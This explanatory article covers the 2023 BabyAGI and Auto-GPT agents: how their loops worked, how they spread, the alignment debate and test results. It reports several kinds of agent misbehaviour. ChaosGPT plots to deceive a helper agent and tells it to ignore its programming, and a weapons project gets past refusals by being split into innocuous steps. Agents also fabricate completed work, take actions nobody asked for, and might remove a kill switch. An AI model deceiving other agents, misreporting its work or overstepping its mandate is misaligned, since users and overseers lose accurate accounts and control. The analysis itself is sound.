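# BabyAGI and the autonomous-agent craze of April 2023

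## What was BabyAGI, and how did its loop work?

BabyAGI is a 140-line Python script that Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, published in April 2023. The user typed in a goal and a first step towards it. The script then sent requests to a language model in a loop. In each round, the model wrote an answer to the step at the top of the list, proposed further steps and sorted those still waiting. BabyAGI came out within days of Auto-GPT, a larger program with a similar aim, and the two set off a wave of excitement and alarm about AI that acts on its own.

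A *language model* is a program, trained on text, that continues or answers the text it receives. OpenAI released GPT-4, its strongest model at the time, in March 2023. Most people used such models through ChatGPT, but developers could also call them from their own code, which sends a piece of text, called the prompt, and gets text back. OpenAI bills these calls by the *token*, a unit of about three quarters of an English word. Each model also has a *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account in one call. A call only returns text, so a reply of "I have booked the flight" does not mean that a flight has been booked. The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a program has to put any earlier information the model needs into the new prompt.

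An *agent* is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next step towards a goal, with little or no human input between steps. The *scaffold* is the ordinary code around the model that writes its prompts, stores its results and runs its tools. A *tool* is a function that the scaffold runs for the model, such as searching the web, writing a file or running code. Nakajima's first published version of BabyAGI had no tools. The user typed in an *objective*, or overall goal, once at the start, and the script kept a *task list*, an ordered queue of steps that it rewrote as it ran.

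### From "AI founder" to to-do list

Nakajima has given two accounts of where the idea came from. He told Kahn (2023) by email, for *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, that it grew out of HustleGPT, that spring's fashion for using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" to generate business ideas, write the plan and draft the marketing. Nakajima thought he might automate the whole process and have GPT-4 run a company by itself. In Fast Company's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, his aim is more modest. He wanted to automate some of his routine work as an investor, such as researching new companies, so he copied his own working day, in which he starts on the first task on his list in the morning, adds tasks as the day goes on, and reorders them at night. The two accounts are compatible, because HustleGPT explains his ambition to automate a whole company, while the script follows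 his to-do routine almost literally. According to Kahn, Nakajima realized only after posting the prototype that it would do better as a general task worker than as a startup founder.

He announced that prototype on Twitter on 28 March 2023 as a "Task-driven Autonomous Agent". A Japanese reader's wiki note, *BabyAGI*, preserves the opening of the thread, which lists GPT-4, Pinecone and LangChain as the agent's ingredients. LangChain is an open-source library for linking model calls together. Pinecone is a commercial *vector database*, which finds texts of similar meaning by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers computed from the texts. Nakajima also published a write-up in the form of a research paper, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*. It has an abstract, a methodology and a section on risks, but no experiments. According to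 a line at the top, GPT-4 wrote the article from the code.

The name came from a friend's half-joking reply to the thread. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person in all kinds of tasks. Nakajima writes in his README for *babyagi* (2023) that he does not mean to imply that his script is one.

Most people ran a cut-down version of the prototype. Nakajima counted 105 lines of code, 13 lines of comments and 22 blank lines in the shorter version. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the repository as created at 00:40 UTC on 3 April 2023, which was late afternoon on 2 April in Seattle. Sources that date BabyAGI to March, including the project's current README, use the prototype's date.

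Because of these cuts, reports of what BabyAGI could do may not apply to the published script. It lacked LangChain, which had offered the easiest route to tools, and it used a different default model. Kahn and Fast Company both describe BabyAGI as software that drives GPT-4. That was true of the prototype, but someone who downloaded the script in its first days and ran it unchanged was not using GPT-4. *Baby AGIを日本語で使いたいメモ(2023/4/4)* (2023), posted by a Japanese user on 4 April, reproduces the script's main functions with the prompts translated and the English originals left in as comments. All three calls there go to text-davinci-003, an older and weaker OpenAI model. Within days the README listed a setting for the model's name, so a user with access to GPT-4 could choose it. By May the usual choice seems to have been gpt-3.5-turbo, a cheaper ChatGPT model. hskimim (2023), in *[오픈 소스 공부]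 babyagi 에 대해 알아보자*, a line-by-line reading of the code in Korean, assumes it throughout.

### One turn of the loop

The task list starts with a single task, which the user also supplies. In later versions, this task defaults to "Develop a task list". Each turn of the loop has five steps.

1. The script takes the first task off the front of the list.
2. It sends the task to the model, and whatever text comes back counts as the result. The script has no test of whether the task succeeded.
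3. It computes an embedding of the result and saves it in the vector database, together with the name of the task.
4. It sends the result back to the model in a second call, which asks for new tasks, and adds these to the end of the list.
5. It sends the whole list to the model in a third call, which asks for a better order, and replaces the old list with the reply.

Nakajima named the three functions that call the model "agents" (an execution agent, a task creation agent and a prioritization agent), and the launch tweet described them as working in harmony. Each function is simpler than the word "agent" suggests. It fills the blanks in a fixed paragraph of English and sends the result to a model. In the version of 4 April, all three functions use the same model.

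| Call | What the script puts in the prompt | What the prompt asks for | Longest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | The objective, the names of up to five past tasks, the current task | A response to the one task, taking the past tasks into account | 2,000 tokens |
| Task creation | The objective, the last result, the name of the task behind it, the tasks still waiting | New tasks that do not overlap with the waiting ones | 100 tokens |
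| Reordering | The names of all waiting tasks, the objective, the number to start from | The same tasks, tidied and in order of priority, with none removed | 1,000 tokens |

According to the README, the script also "enriches" each result before storing it. In the code, this step is a placeholder that wraps the text in a small container, with a comment marking where other developers can add something useful.

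In the last step, the model's reply to the reordering call becomes the new task list. The script discards the old queue, splits the reply at the line breaks, and keeps every line that contains a full stop, assuming that a number comes before the stop and a task after it. If the model rewords a task, the script will later execute the reworded version, and if the model leaves one out, the task is lost. The model therefore maintains the task list as well as carrying out the tasks, and the script has no separate copy of the list to check against.

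### A list with no end

The published loop has no step for checking whether the objective has been met. The README describes "an infinite loop", and Nakajima advertised in a tweet that the three agents would go on "forever". None of the three prompts includes a question about whether the work is finished, and the task creation prompt calls for new tasks with no option to reply that there are none.

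The length of the list follows a simple rule. Each turn removes one task and adds however many the creation call produces:

next length = current length − 1 + new tasks

The list gets shorter only when a step produces no new tasks. It stays the same length if the step produces one new task, and grows if it produces more. If every step produces *n* new tasks, a list that began with one task holds 1 + *k*(*n* − 1) after *k* steps. At three new tasks per step, fifty steps leave fifty tasks done and 101 waiting. Each step also uses more tokens as the list grows, because the creation and reordering prompts both contain the full waiting list.

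*How Autonomous AI Agents Leverage Text Completion Capabilities*, by the software company SEP, includes a run that fits the rule. The objective was to write a short summary history of neural networks. After the first turn, six tasks were waiting. Some turns later, the creation call returned ten new ones, including the ethics of neural networks in autonomous weapons and their potential in climate modelling, and the reordered list had nineteen entries. Nine of those were old, which implies that the list had ten before the step (10 − 1 + 10 = 19).

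The write-up by GPT-4 had already listed this among the risks, under the heading of system overload, in case the system generated tasks faster than it completed them. hskimim was a little more hopeful. Since new tasks may not overlap with waiting ones, he expected the supply to dwindle eventually, though only after so many turns that a user would do better to set a limit. I̶t̶ 

is a weak brake, because the prompt rules out overlap only with tasks that are still waiting. The creation call sees the task just finished and no earlier ones, so a step completed ten turns ago can come back as a new idea, and SEP saw finished tasks return to the list in its own tests.

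The rule assumes that the model follows the instruction to remove nothing and that its reply fits within the length limit, and neither is certain. *BabyAGIを触って、ソースを読んでみる*, another Japanese reading of the code, prints the log of a run on gpt-3.5-turbo with the objective "Solve world hunger". The list went from five tasks to four and stayed at four. In both four-item lists the last entry breaks off mid-sentence, as one would expect if the reply had hit its limit. The list probably stayed short because the end of it kept being cut off.

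In practice, a run ended when somebody stopped it. The world hunger log ends with the user pressing Ctrl-C during the fourth task, and its author writes that he could not predict when the process would converge or what budget it would need. The version that hskimim read in May stops if the task list is empty, though the queue rule makes that unlikely. Nakajima warns in the README that running the script continuously can lead to high API usage.

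### The weather in San Francisco

The clearest short example of the loop is in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which rebuilds the script with LangChain's own library and includes the code and a complete run. This version keeps Nakajima's three prompts and his order of steps, replaces Pinecone with a free database that runs on the user's own machine, and adds an optional cap on the number of turns, set to three for the demonstration. The objective was "Write a weather report for SF today", and the first task was to make a to-do list.

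The model answered the first task with four items: check the temperature range, gather temperature data, analyze the data and write the report, publish the report. These four lines were only a result, and did not go onto the list themselves. The creation call read them and produced tasks of its own, and after reordering five were waiting:

- gather data on the expected temperature range
- collect data on the expected precipitation
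- analyze the data and create a weather report
- check the current weather conditions
- publish the weather report

The plan is sensible so far, and a person could finish it in five steps. The script took the first task, and the model generated the reply that it had gathered the data and that the forecast was for a low of 55 degrees Fahrenheit and a high of 68. The creation call then added five more tasks, including calculating the average temperature, researching historical weather patterns for the day, and comparing the forecast with the historical average. Now nine were waiting (5 − 1 + 5). Writing the report had been two places from the front once the temperature task was done, but the reordering moved it to eighth. One of the seven tasks ahead of it was to determine the probability of rain, and collecting data on rain was still a separate item on the list.

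On the third turn, the task was to check current conditions. The model returned a temperature of about 65 degrees, clear skies, and a range for the day of 60 to 70. The run then hit the cap and ended without a weather report.

The program could not look up any of these figures because it had no weather service or web search, and its prompts did not include the day's date. The model produced the kind of sentence that usually follows a request to gather temperature data, including the claim to have gathered it. This is a *hallucination*, a false statement that a model presents as fact. LangChain's guide openly describes BabyAGI in its opening lines as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

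### Why the second forecast contradicted the first

Invention alone does not explain why the range changed from 55–68 to 60–70 between one step and the next, because a model will usually repeat a figure it has made up if that figure is in its prompt. Randomness is also an unlikely cause, because the guide sets the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero.

The explanation is in the code that looks up past work. Before each execution call, the scaffold searches the vector database for up to five earlier entries and puts them into the prompt as "previously completed tasks". In LangChain's code, the search returns only the names of those tasks, not their results. On the third turn, therefore, the prompt listed "Gather data on the expected temperature range for the day" as complete but did not include the numbers 55 and 68. When asked about the weather, the model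 made up a range again, and the new one happened to be different.

Nakajima's script does the same, so LangChain did not introduce this behavior when rebuilding it. A Chinese commentary on the source code, *通过prompt和context约束GPT4*, reproduces his retrieval function, whose last line returns only the task name from each match. The script also saves the full text of each result in the database, beside the name. hskimim noticed this as well and commented in the code that the search returns the task itself, not its result.

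The search also always uses the objective as its query, whatever the current task is. A step about rainfall and a step about publishing get the same five names, unless a newly stored result is closer to the objective than an old one. In the world hunger log, the first two tasks, drawing up a task list and running an outreach campaign, came with identical context. hskimim reads the fixed query as a deliberate choice that keeps every step tied to what the user wanted. That may be right, but it also means that the script never searches for the earlier work that the current step needs.

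In the same log, the model drew a conclusion from a task's name without seeing its results. One of the past tasks in its context was to research successful models of food banks, evidently left in the database by an earlier run. The prompt included no findings from that research, but the model began its next answer by stating that, on the basis of the completed tasks, it was clear that food banks, cooperatives and community gardens can help.

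Some information did get through in the names of new tasks. The creation call receives the latest result in full, so the model could copy a detail from it into a task name. Some task names in the world hunger log are a whole paragraph long and carried much more information than a short label would. In the weather run, the names stayed short and the figures were lost.

Returning the results along with the names would have taken a very small change to the code, but it would have run into the limit of the context window. An execution reply could be up to 2,000 tokens long, so five might total 10,000. A comment in the code that hskimim read gives the model's limit as 4,097 tokens for the prompt and reply together.

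## How did BabyAGI and Auto-GPT spread, and what did people hope and fear?

BabyAGI became famous together with Auto-GPT, a program that could carry out some of the steps that BabyAGI only wrote about. Auto-GPT's author, Toran Bruce Richards, is a game developer in Scotland who had run his own studio, Significant Gravitas, since 2018. He originally wanted an agent to email him the day's AI news. According to Fast Company, while working on it he concluded that language models were poor at long-term planning and at adjusting their approach to feedback, and he wrote Auto-GPT to make up for both weaknesses.

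### How Auto-GPT acted

The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The sample agent on the project's GitHub page was Chef-GPT, whose job was to build up businesses to increase its net worth. In each turn, the scaffold prompted the model for a reply with fixed parts: a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, a criticism of its own approach, and one command to run. The scaffold then ran the command and put the outcome into the next prompt. *Auto-GPT* (Corin, 2023) includes the first turn of a run about an investment portfolio. The model wrote that it needed to know the state of the financial market and would start with a Google search, because informed decisions need current information.

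BabyAGI treated the model's text as the result of a step, while Auto-GPT carried out the action named in the text and gave the model the outcome. According to Kahn, several developers, including a team at LangChain, soon built versions of BabyAGI that could also act on the internet.

Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's README from April 2023, listed web searches, access to popular websites, file storage, long-term and short-term memory, and additional GPT-4 instances that the agent could start itself. The program could also run code, generate images and speak through a speech service. Users could add plug-ins, but the README warned that a malicious one could steal their API keys.

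By default, Auto-GPT stopped for the user's approval before running a command. The user typed "y" to allow one command, "y" with a number to allow that many in a row, or "n" to quit, and could also write feedback to the model. Adding "continuous" to the start command removed this check. The README marked this mode with a skull, advised against using it, and warned that the AI might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". For tasks with high security needs, it recommended a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the program away from the user's files.

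### From a quiet release to 33,000 stars

Sources give two release dates for Auto-GPT. Kahn writes that Richards uploaded it on 30 March 2023. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet trends, dates the first version to 16 March, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and gives its original name as a variant of "Entrepreneur-GPT". The earlier date is very probably right. On 30 March, Richards tweeted the "latest demo", which implies earlier ones, and announced that users could "now" set the program any task they liked, whereas the first version was meant to test whether GPT-4 could succeed in business. So he probably publicized a general-purpose version on 30 March, two days after Nakajima had announced the prototype of BabyAGI.

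That demo drew only about 10,600 views in two weeks. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at OpenAI, reached far more people with a tweet on 2 April that called "AutoGPTs" the next frontier of prompt engineering, the craft of wording a model's input. The tweet got over 4,700 likes in ten days, and Know Your Meme credits it with the surge of interest that followed. By using the program's name in the plural, Karpathy also made it a word for the whole class, which is why Kahn could describe BabyAGI as one version of "AutoGPT".

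On 3 April, the day after the tweet, Auto-GPT was the top trending project on GitHub worldwide. BabyAGI's repository appeared within hours. Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, covered Auto-GPT on 4 April. By 12 April, Auto-GPT was trending on Twitter, with over 6,600 tweets, and had more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can leave with one click, so the count measures interest rather than use. At least two years after its release, *babyagi* had 22,148 stars, fewer than Auto-GPT had collected in its first four weeks.

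Fortune published Kahn's article on 15 April. At first, trying either program required installing it from the command line and setting up a paid OpenAI account. By 25 April, when ETCentric published *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* (2023), people could instead type a goal into the websites AgentGPT and GodMode.

The programs drew attention so quickly that informed readers confused them. In *AI #6*, an issue of a widely read weekly AI newsletter, Mowshowitz (2023) described "AutoGPT" as the work of a venture capitalist who had GPT-4 write both the code and the accompanying paper. The venture capitalist was Nakajima, and his program was BabyAGI. Mowshowitz corrected the mistake the following week.

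Kahn attributes BabyAGI's popularity to its whimsical name and to code that was simpler than Auto-GPT's. The simpler code probably mattered more to developers, who could read the whole script in a few minutes and start changing it. The name helped with everyone else because it put "AGI" into headlines. Nakajima was new to GitHub and had not expected other people to run his code. Timing must have helped both programs, since GPT-4 was less than three weeks old when Karpathy tweeted and many people were looking for something to do with it. Both programs were also free, apart from OpenAI's charges for each call.

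### A partner in the fund

Karpathy hoped that calls to GPT could be strung together into programs, like instructions on a computer, each of which does little alone. The scaffold would define the tools and the loop, and move data in and out of the context window, much as an operating system moves data between disk and memory. *Agentic Mess*, a fictional scenario about agents going wrong, credits him with calling the wave of new projects a "Cambrian explosion", after the burst of new animal forms over 500 million years ago.

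Most of the other hopes were about business. Nakajima was considering making his agent a partner in his venture capital fund, which Mowshowitz thought was very premature. Kahn describes people tweeting videos of BabyAGI looking for sales prospects. Others used Auto-GPT to research products or prepare podcasts, and several had agents write, test and debug software. These reports came mostly from the users, and a video of an agent at work is weak evidence that the work was good. Auto-GPT's README made more modest claims than many of the program's fans did. It stated that Auto-GPT might not perform well in complex business situations and added, "if it actually does, please share your results!"

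The investor Nathan Benaich, founder of the London firm Air Street Capital, told Kahn that there was "definitely an exciting opportunity here". He also said it was unclear what agents were suited to and how well they would handle the many unusual tasks that a mass of users would bring. Kahn thought free programs might threaten startups building commercial assistants, such as Adept, which had raised $415 million, and Inflection, which had raised $225 million.

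In a tweet that ETCentric quotes, Richards wrote that Auto-GPT could save humanity from mass job loss caused by "closed-source AI", because everyone would have their own team of agents. But Auto-GPT depended on OpenAI's closed models at the time, so those agents would have too. Benaich expected that free models as capable as GPT-4 might remove that dependence later.

### ChaosGPT and the paperclips

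The craze began during an argument about whether AI was moving too fast. In late March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI as a threat to human survival, replied in Time magazine that the letter did not go far enough. Mowshowitz's *AI #5* recounts that OpenAI announced plug-ins the same week that connected GPT-4 to outside services, including users' email. Fast Company expected autonomous agents to strengthen the calls for a pause. But the proposed pause would not have stopped the agents, because it applied only to training new models, and Richards and Nakajima had just written scaffolds for a model that was already on sale.

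Within days, an anonymous user set up a modified copy of Auto-GPT named ChaosGPT and gave it five goals: to wipe out the human race, rule the world, spread chaos, manipulate people into obedience, and live forever. The user ran it in continuous mode and posted a video of the run. The video was about 25 minutes long, according to Futurism, and got over 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme.

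Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to Destroy Humanity* reports that ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. The account's first tweet is dated 5 April. ChaosGPT also started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to research weapons further. When the second agent replied that it was focused on peace, ChaosGPT made a plan to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. That failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. Its tweets aroused some curiosity but had no other effect.

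BGR's *AI Bot Tweets Out Plan To 'Eliminate' Humanity* credits the helper's refusal partly to protections in "OpenAI's base Auto-GPT programming", but Auto-GPT was not an OpenAI product, and the refusal most likely came from how OpenAI had trained the model. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that ChaosGPT also ran on GPT-3.5. If so, ChaosGPT and its helper used the same model. Its training against harmful requests worked when an agent asked it directly for help with weapons, but failed when the scaffold split the same project into harmless-looking steps such as a web search.

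The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* judged that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to do harm, and that the worst it could do was tweet. The nonprofit was more worried about the user, and used the case to illustrate the "unilateralist's curse," in which many people can each take a risky step alone, so the most reckless of them decides whether it happens.

A second favourite test was to ask an agent to make paperclips. In *Paperclip Maximizer*, a well-known thought experiment, a powerful AI pursues a goal alien to human values, such as making paperclips, and destroys humanity as a side effect by using up the resources people need. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter reported that "make paperclips" was the most common trial task in Auto-GPT's chat group. Nakajima also tried paperclips with his own agent, which first produced safety measures. This offers limited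 reassurance, because GPT-4's training text evidently included the story. The paper it wrote for Nakajima names the "paperclips AI apocalypse" among its worst cases, and a model that continues text may well follow the word "paperclips" with talk of safety. The test also captures only the popular reading of the story, in which people give an AI a badly chosen instruction. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a different failure, in which people try to give an AI one goal and it ends up with another.

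Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, took a middle position in Kahn's article. He said language models were quite limited, but agents built on them were potentially much more powerful, and it was easy to imagine cases in which they "would be difficult to control". He thought the most immediate risk was an unexpectedly large bill from OpenAI. Kahn added the risks of cyberattacks, fraud and automated misinformation, and the more mundane one that an agent might buy something or make an appointment that its user did not want.

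Neidle (2023), a British tax lawyer, asked an Auto-GPT agent to find advisers who were marketing tax avoidance schemes. It found some and then, without being instructed to, set out to inform the tax authority. It spent about half an hour trying to work out how to post on Twitter and failed, largely because Twitter had closed the interface described in its training data.

### Did the scaffold make a harmless model dangerous?

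People who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, had mostly thought of GPT-4 as a system that answers questions. Such a system might describe how to build a fusion plant without taking any steps to get one built. Agents made this view harder to hold. *Auto-GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said the program might not be dangerous in itself but warned that someone could now stumble onto something that was.

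Seth Herd, who writes about alignment from a background in cognitive science, was both more frightened and more hopeful. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Herd (2023) argued that the loop let a language model direct its own work, remember past events, and reflect on its own output, abilities that human thinking depends on and that the model had lacked. He expected the internet to be full of such bots within a year. Watching ChaosGPT gave him his first visceral fear of AI. It was too stupid to get far, he wrote, but each improvement in models or scaffolds would make it smarter.

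Herd wrote that the programs check whether they are making progress on their main goal, but the published BabyAGI does not do this. He conceded that the existing versions were limited and error-prone, but reasoned that since they had taken only a few days to build, improvements might come easily too.

The same design gave him hope, because the agents took their goals and wrote out their reasoning in English, so a person could read what they were about to do. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* develops this view at length. In ordinary deep learning, developers express a goal as a mathematical function and train a network on it, and they may not find out what the network has learned to pursue. A language agent's goal is a sentence that anyone can read and edit. The paper therefore recommends giving priority to researching such agents and building more of them.

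Mowshowitz reached a similar recommendation from a gloomier starting point. In *AI #5* he had called giving an AI its own agency and motivation the worst thing a company could work on, but a week later he was glad that people were doing it. In *On AutoGPT*, Mowshowitz (2023) argues that people will turn language models into agents whatever anyone advises, and that ChaosGPT shows some of them will choose the worst goals they can think of. If they wait until models are very capable, the world will face powerful agents all at once, a danger he calls an "agent overhang". If they start with weak models, agents will improve gradually, and early accidents will warn people while the damage is still small. A reply in the *Auto-GPT* thread also argued that a crude agent might cause a disaster that people could contain, and so push governments to act.

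One reader called this "really bad reasoning", because the only evidence that people would not refrain from building agents was that somebody had built Auto-GPT, and nobody had seriously tried to dissuade them. Safety researchers had offered only weak resistance, and the policy specialists among them were not calling for bans or for OpenAI to withdraw its plug-ins. The objection has some merit, because every call in these programs went through OpenAI, which could have tried to forbid such use. But a ban on a loop that an amateur could write in an afternoon would have been hard to enforce, and the first capable open models were already circulating. A different weakness in Mowshowitz's argument is that it assumes people will heed the fire alarms, though he was pessimistic about that in the same essay.

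Sarah Constantin, whose essay Mowshowitz discusses, doubted that programs like Auto-GPT were on the path to dangerous AI. She thought a dangerous agent would need to understand cause and effect and to keep its goal even when its way of describing the world changed. She did not expect AI to do both in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s. Mowshowitz agreed that Auto-GPT could not keep a goal like this, but thought years of tinkering with scaffolds would fix the problem, because a working agent would be worth so much money.

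Herd also replied to Mowshowitz, claiming that agents of this kind were "inherently easy to align", at least on the surface. A user could tell one to make money selling shoes and also to make the world a better place, or to check before spending more than a set amount. Another reader objected that this worked only because OpenAI had put great effort into training its models to behave, and that anyone with a leaked model could train the good behavior away. Herd accepted that the bots benefited from this training. He had never held that written goals solved the whole problem. A user can choose a bad goal, and an agent can misread a good one or lose it among its subtasks.

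Two readers of *On AutoGPT* ran small tests of whether GPT models would misread a request. The first told GPT-3 that Tom asks an AI assistant to end cancer and it kills all life on Earth, then asked whether the assistant had satisfied Tom's request. The reader ran this four times and counted two of the answers as a technical yes. The second reader asked GPT-4 the question four times and had it reduce each answer to yes or no, and all four were no. The first reader called this tentative good news, but could still imagine a run whose log filled with warnings about the plan while part of the scaffold checked only whether each step served the goal, and carried on. Reasoning in plain English helps only if a person or another part of the program reads it and can stop the run, and in continuous mode Auto-GPT did not wait for anyone to do so.

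Another reader wrote a "kill switch" for Auto-GPT and submitted it to the project. Someone replied that it would be harder to build an agent that would not notice the switch and remove it.

Herd revisited his post after OpenAI's o1 and other models trained to reason step by step came out. He wrote that progress on agents had been slower than he expected, partly because earlier models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had assumed, and partly because they had trouble reading web pages without vision. He still thought agents built on language models were likely to be the first truly dangerous AI systems. He also still thought they had a safety advantage, but now attributed it mainly to the models being trained to follow instructions as intended.

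## What could the agents of 2023 do, and why did they so often fail?

In 2023, agents did best at open-ended jobs where a rough answer was useful and a person could fix it afterwards, and they failed at most jobs that needed an exact result. One user had Auto-GPT research headphones and summarize the best ones. Another had it go through recent news and draft an outline for a podcast. Small mistakes mattered little in either case, because a list of headphones with one bad entry is still worth reading and a podcast host will rework the outline anyway.

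Agents could also write small programs, though this took more work from the user. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* rates BabyAGI's abilities as limited beyond making lists, but reports that some users got accurate code from it after a lot of guidance. In the article's example, a coding agent inspired by Nakajima's script ran in a loop until its code passed tests the user had written for the feature. The tests provided an outside check on the work, which the published BabyAGI lacked.

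Many of the successes on Twitter were smaller than they sounded. According to New Atlas' *The insane promise*, written about a month after Auto-GPT's release, a "whole website" was usually a contact form with a font and a colored background. Joshua Browder, the CEO of the consumer app DoNotPay, said Auto-GPT had made him $217.85 better off, mostly by canceling subscriptions and complaining about airplane Wi-Fi. The reporter suspected that DoNotPay's own software had done most of this.

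The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent* describes a better result. Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student, asked Auto-GPT to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the next Friday. When its Google searches found nothing suitable, the program changed its code and tried another search engine. O'Dell says it also booked a table, which he had not asked it to do. He does not mention a confirmation from the restaurant, so the booking may have existed only in the program's output.

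### Three web pages in 45 minutes

Journalists who tried the agents on ordinary jobs were mostly disappointed. Will Knight of Wired asked Auto-GPT for a public figure's email address, and it failed to find the right one.

Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware tried both programs over a couple of weeks and found no practical use that either handled well. In his best session with Auto-GPT, the program took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to produce a three-page HTML website for an imaginary company, Geek-in-Chief Designs. He had told it that the company collected no user data, but it wrote a privacy policy listing names, addresses and browsing behavior among the data the company might collect. It also wrote a home page praising a team of experienced developers that did not exist.

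In another session, the model wrote that it would test a draft Windows 11 tutorial on a sample group of users. Piltch approved the step out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, the program reported that it had refined the tutorial based on the feedback. The text had barely changed, and it still confused the Windows Start menu with Start11, a separate product.

Piltch asked BabyAGI for five Windows tutorials. It listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial, then replaced the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. He had to stop the run himself. The tutorials were a little more accurate than Auto-GPT's.

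He thought the biggest problem was that agents did not ask questions. A human designer would have asked him for details about the company, while Auto-GPT made them up. He also complained that users could not correct an agent partway through. That was true of BabyAGI, but Auto-GPT accepted written feedback whenever it stopped for approval, so he could have objected to the privacy policy. Still, reading and correcting dozens of steps would have taken much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

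A reporter at New Atlas had Auto-GPT collect five easy campfire songs with lyrics and chords. It did reasonably well, although it swapped one song without mentioning it. Then it started over and spent ten or more steps browsing music websites until the reporter stopped it. An agent meant to design a birthday card produced the text it had been given and three short bullet points. Another, meant to find technology stories, got stuck in a loop of Google searches almost at once.

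LangChain's developers wrote in their JavaScript guide to *babyagi* that, without tools, it succeeds in making a list of tasks but gives no concrete results when it carries them out. Nakajima (2026), BabyAGI's creator, said in a conference talk, *Active Graph Agent Runtime (BabyAGI 4)*, that the original system did not work. Since plenty of people had run the code, he presumably meant that it did not achieve the objectives they typed in.

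### What the controlled tests measured

Researchers seldom tested BabyAGI itself. The best numbers come from Auto-GPT and from agents built along similar lines.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps to answer. One of the easier ones asks how many patients enrolled in an acne trial, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. Each question has one short correct answer, so a program can mark the answers. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps, Level 2 questions roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions any number.

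| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 with plug-ins chosen by hand | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Auto-GPT on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |

These percentages work out to 22 correct answers out of 466 for Auto-GPT and about 20 for GPT-4 alone. Auto-GPT did only slightly better even though it could search the web, which GPT-4 alone could not, and it took about forty times as long on Level 1. GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, got about 32 right without tools. The test was probably not rigged against Auto-GPT, since someone who worked at Auto-GPT co-wrote the paper.

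GAIA gives credit only for exact answers, so it barely tests open-ended research, where agents were most useful. BabyAGI's published script could not open a web page or a file, so it would probably have done no better on GAIA than the model alone.

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested the same Auto-GPT design with different models. The first test was WebShop, a simulated store with over a million products copied from Amazon. The agent got a description of an item and had to buy one that matched in every respect, including options and price. It succeeded in 12 of 50 tries with GPT-4, 7 with Anthropic's Claude, and 6 with GPT-3.5. Vicuna, a small open model, scored zero because it could not reply in the format the scaffold required.

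The second test, ALFWorld, is a text game about household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. GPT-4 completed 65 of 134 games, while Claude completed 11 and GPT-3.5 completed 10. A small model trained on examples of the task completed about 41, more than any of the general models except GPT-4.

BabyAGI would have needed added tools to attempt either test, because both require actions. The differences in performance between the models are still relevant to BabyAGI, since many of its early users ran it on models weaker than GPT-4.

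The third study came from ARC Evals, later renamed METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an AI could make money, copy itself to new computers and adapt to obstacles without human help. The researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each the same twelve tasks. People watched the runs and stepped in when a model refused a task, because the study was meant to measure ability.

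The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks. All four agents found a password in a computer's files, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent set up a usable Bitcoin wallet or counted the dogs in a picture. The agents often made plausible plans and carried out many single steps well, but they could not get past the difficulties that came up in longer tasks.

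Kinniment and colleagues meant their agents to perform about as well as the public ones, and cited BabyAGI and Auto-GPT as related designs. But their agents could run code and see the results of their earlier actions. BabyAGI could do neither, so it would probably have completed fewer tasks.

### How the runs went wrong

In one common failure, the model invented a result and the program then treated it as fact. BabyAGI was especially prone to this, as the San Francisco weather run showed. Auto-GPT ran real commands, but its model could still describe actions that no command had performed. In Piltch's website session, the model wrote about uploading the pages to a server, although he had given it no login and knew of no upload function. Its next output mentioned "our successes with FTP(S) transfer". By then the upload was part of the text the model was continuing, and nothing there contradicted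 it.

Giving BabyAGI a search tool did not fix the problem. In LangChain's second demonstration for *babyagi*, the objective was a short weather report for San Francisco, and the model could search the web. One search returned "7-hour rain and snow with 24-hour rain accumulation", which reads like the label of a weather map, and the model presented it as the city's forecast. When the task was to create a graph, the model returned a sentence describing a graph, and one turn later it wrote that the forecast could be seen "in the graph created".

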